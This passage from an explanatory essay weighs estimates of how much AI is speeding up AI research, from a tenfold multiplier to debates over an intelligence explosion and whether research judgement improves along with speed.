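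Squaring makes the uncertainty much larger. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would imply 3.2 times as much labour, and 2.8, the top of its confidence interval, would imply 21 times as much. These multiples don't allow for new ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra pictures a tenfold speed-up as putting researchers in a "time warp bubble", where they live through ten days for each day outside and do everything ten times faster. Cotra warns against picturing it as giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same unit, "serial labor acceleration", as how much faster a company's staff would have to work without any AI to be as well off as they are with it.

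This applies the time-multiplier view to the staff of one company. A brilliant suggestion that saves a team nine days of work counts the same as nine days of routine programming.

Other estimates of the speed-up differ widely. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but its *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) used several economic models to estimate what the extra code was worth. If the new code was as good as the old, all the models implied that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

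| Measure | Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, including models from all developers | METR | 1.4 |
| Test scores of Anthropic's models | METR | 1.9 |
| Output of Anthropic's researchers, from coding agents alone | Kwa | More than 2 |
| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | Cotra, Denain and Cunningham | 7 |
| Code merged per person at Anthropic | Anthropic | 8 |
| Labour of Anthropic's researchers | Cotra | About 10 |
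| The same, in the staff's own estimate | Cotra | About 12 |

Even in the field with the best data, the multiplier may be anywhere from 1.4 to 12, depending on what people count. None of these figures exactly matches the multiplier in the AI 2027 forecast, which compares progress in algorithms with and without AI help and excludes growth in computing power. The closest is Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for the growth from algorithms.

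### Why a faster laboratory need not have a new kind of ability

None of these figures shows whether AI has brought a new kind of ability to research. A company could double its pace by testing the same ideas sooner, or by having better ideas and testing fewer of them. As in the attempts model, it would reach the same result on the same date either way.

METR's finding about training compute rules out the explanation that Anthropic just began adding computing power faster. Anthropic could still have made more progress with the same computers by fixing bugs before a run starts, keeping the machines busy overnight or choosing more informative experiments. Of these, only choosing better experiments requires better scientific judgement. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic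 described "signs of life".

These measurements are therefore little evidence for or against a difference in quality. They do show that a large quantitative gain is already happening, which surprised some of the subject's closest observers. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Whether faster research leads to superintelligence

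In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who together gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Several forecasters now expect something similar much sooner, mostly because they think AI will speed up its own development.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. Better AI systems supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better systems. Davidson takes METR's result to suggest that the first stage is much stronger than expected, since about two years' worth of ordinary progress seems to have produced a great deal of extra labour.

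The middle stage is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubled pace is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it is consistent with the milder view that a shortage of compute will stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may work only in very large training runs, so researchers couldn't discover them by running small experiments faster. Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than it seemed but "could still go either way".

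Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role should take the faster progress as a sign that the last stage is stronger, because research effort must then be producing more than expected. This doesn't fully answer nostalgebraist, because a new training method can make progress easier for a while without making each later improvement easier.

Like most growth models, Davidson's loop counts a better researcher as more hours of work, so it can predict rapid improvement without specifying whether the resulting systems would have a different kind of ability.

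Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how strong this loop is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, meaning one that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20%, and during the conversation gives a range of 10 to 20% for the next three years.

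Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that and today's weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly, including AI's need for far more data than people to learn the same thing. He infers a gain in quality from a gain in speed by assuming that enough fast research will find a better way to learn. The AI 2027 forecast he co-wrote also relied on a large gain in judgement.

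Erdil doubts that better AI systems could keep speeding up research for long with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and calls this superintelligence. Most definitions require more. Good required a machine to far surpass the cleverest person, and Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of experts. But if developers could run millions of copies of such a system at high speed, the copies together might meet the higher standard, and Patel's forecast of superintelligence could come true through speed and numbers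 alone.

### Whether judgement improves along with speed

Forecasters' dates depend partly on how fast developers can add computing power, but the deeper disagreement is about judgement, the ability to choose which ideas are worth testing. Coding agents have clearly made it quicker to test an idea, but it is much less clear that AI is getting better at choosing ideas at anything like the same rate.

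Toby Ord doubts that choosing experiments and finding new concepts will speed up as coding has. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a related prediction in October 2026 that engineering would advance rapidly but would not produce models of a different nature. If they are right, laboratories will build better versions of today's systems much sooner, but will still depend on people for the ideas that change how those systems work.

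Patel thinks AI research needs fewer such ideas than mathematics does, because a company can use a training method without understanding why it works. Patel argues that AI research advances largely through persistence and connecting ideas in neighbouring areas, which AI already does extremely well.

The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years before researchers at Google published it in 2017. The transformer is the design behind almost all current language models. Its main ingredient is attention, a way for a model to pick out the relevant parts of a text. Many researchers already knew by then that attention helped models pass information across long sequences and train on many chips at once.

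This is a good example of an idea that people missed even though they had what they needed. But the right combination is easier to see afterwards than it was to pick out from all the others that looked promising in 2015. Persistence also takes fewer resources in mathematics than in AI research. OpenAI's model could fail on about nine out of ten open problems without much waste, because a failed proof uses up little more than the tokens it took to generate. In AI research, a failed idea may use up a training run. A laboratory with limited computing power can't test every idea, so it needs to choose well which ones to try.

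Cotra's tenfold estimate is indirect evidence of how much AI already does besides coding. If coding used to take up 80% of a researcher's time, and AI made it instantaneous but helped with nothing else, the researcher would be only five times faster. To make researchers ten times faster, AI would have to take over nine-tenths of their work. So either the estimate is too high, or AI has begun to help with much more than coding, or researchers can partly replace careful thought with more experiments.

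There is some evidence that AI is doing more than coding. Patel reports that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But leading a project may mostly involve breaking someone else's goal into steps and carrying them out. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself, which suggests that people were still making the most important choices.

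A laboratory could test an AI system's judgement separately from its speed by having the system and the laboratory's most experienced researchers rank the same proposed experiments. It could then run a random selection and see whose top-ranked experiments were most informative. A system that ranked them no better than an average researcher could still speed up the work enormously by running the experiments people chose. If it consistently ranked them better than the best researchers, the laboratory would need fewer experiments for each discovery, and forecasts based only on faster coding would underestimate the pace of progress.
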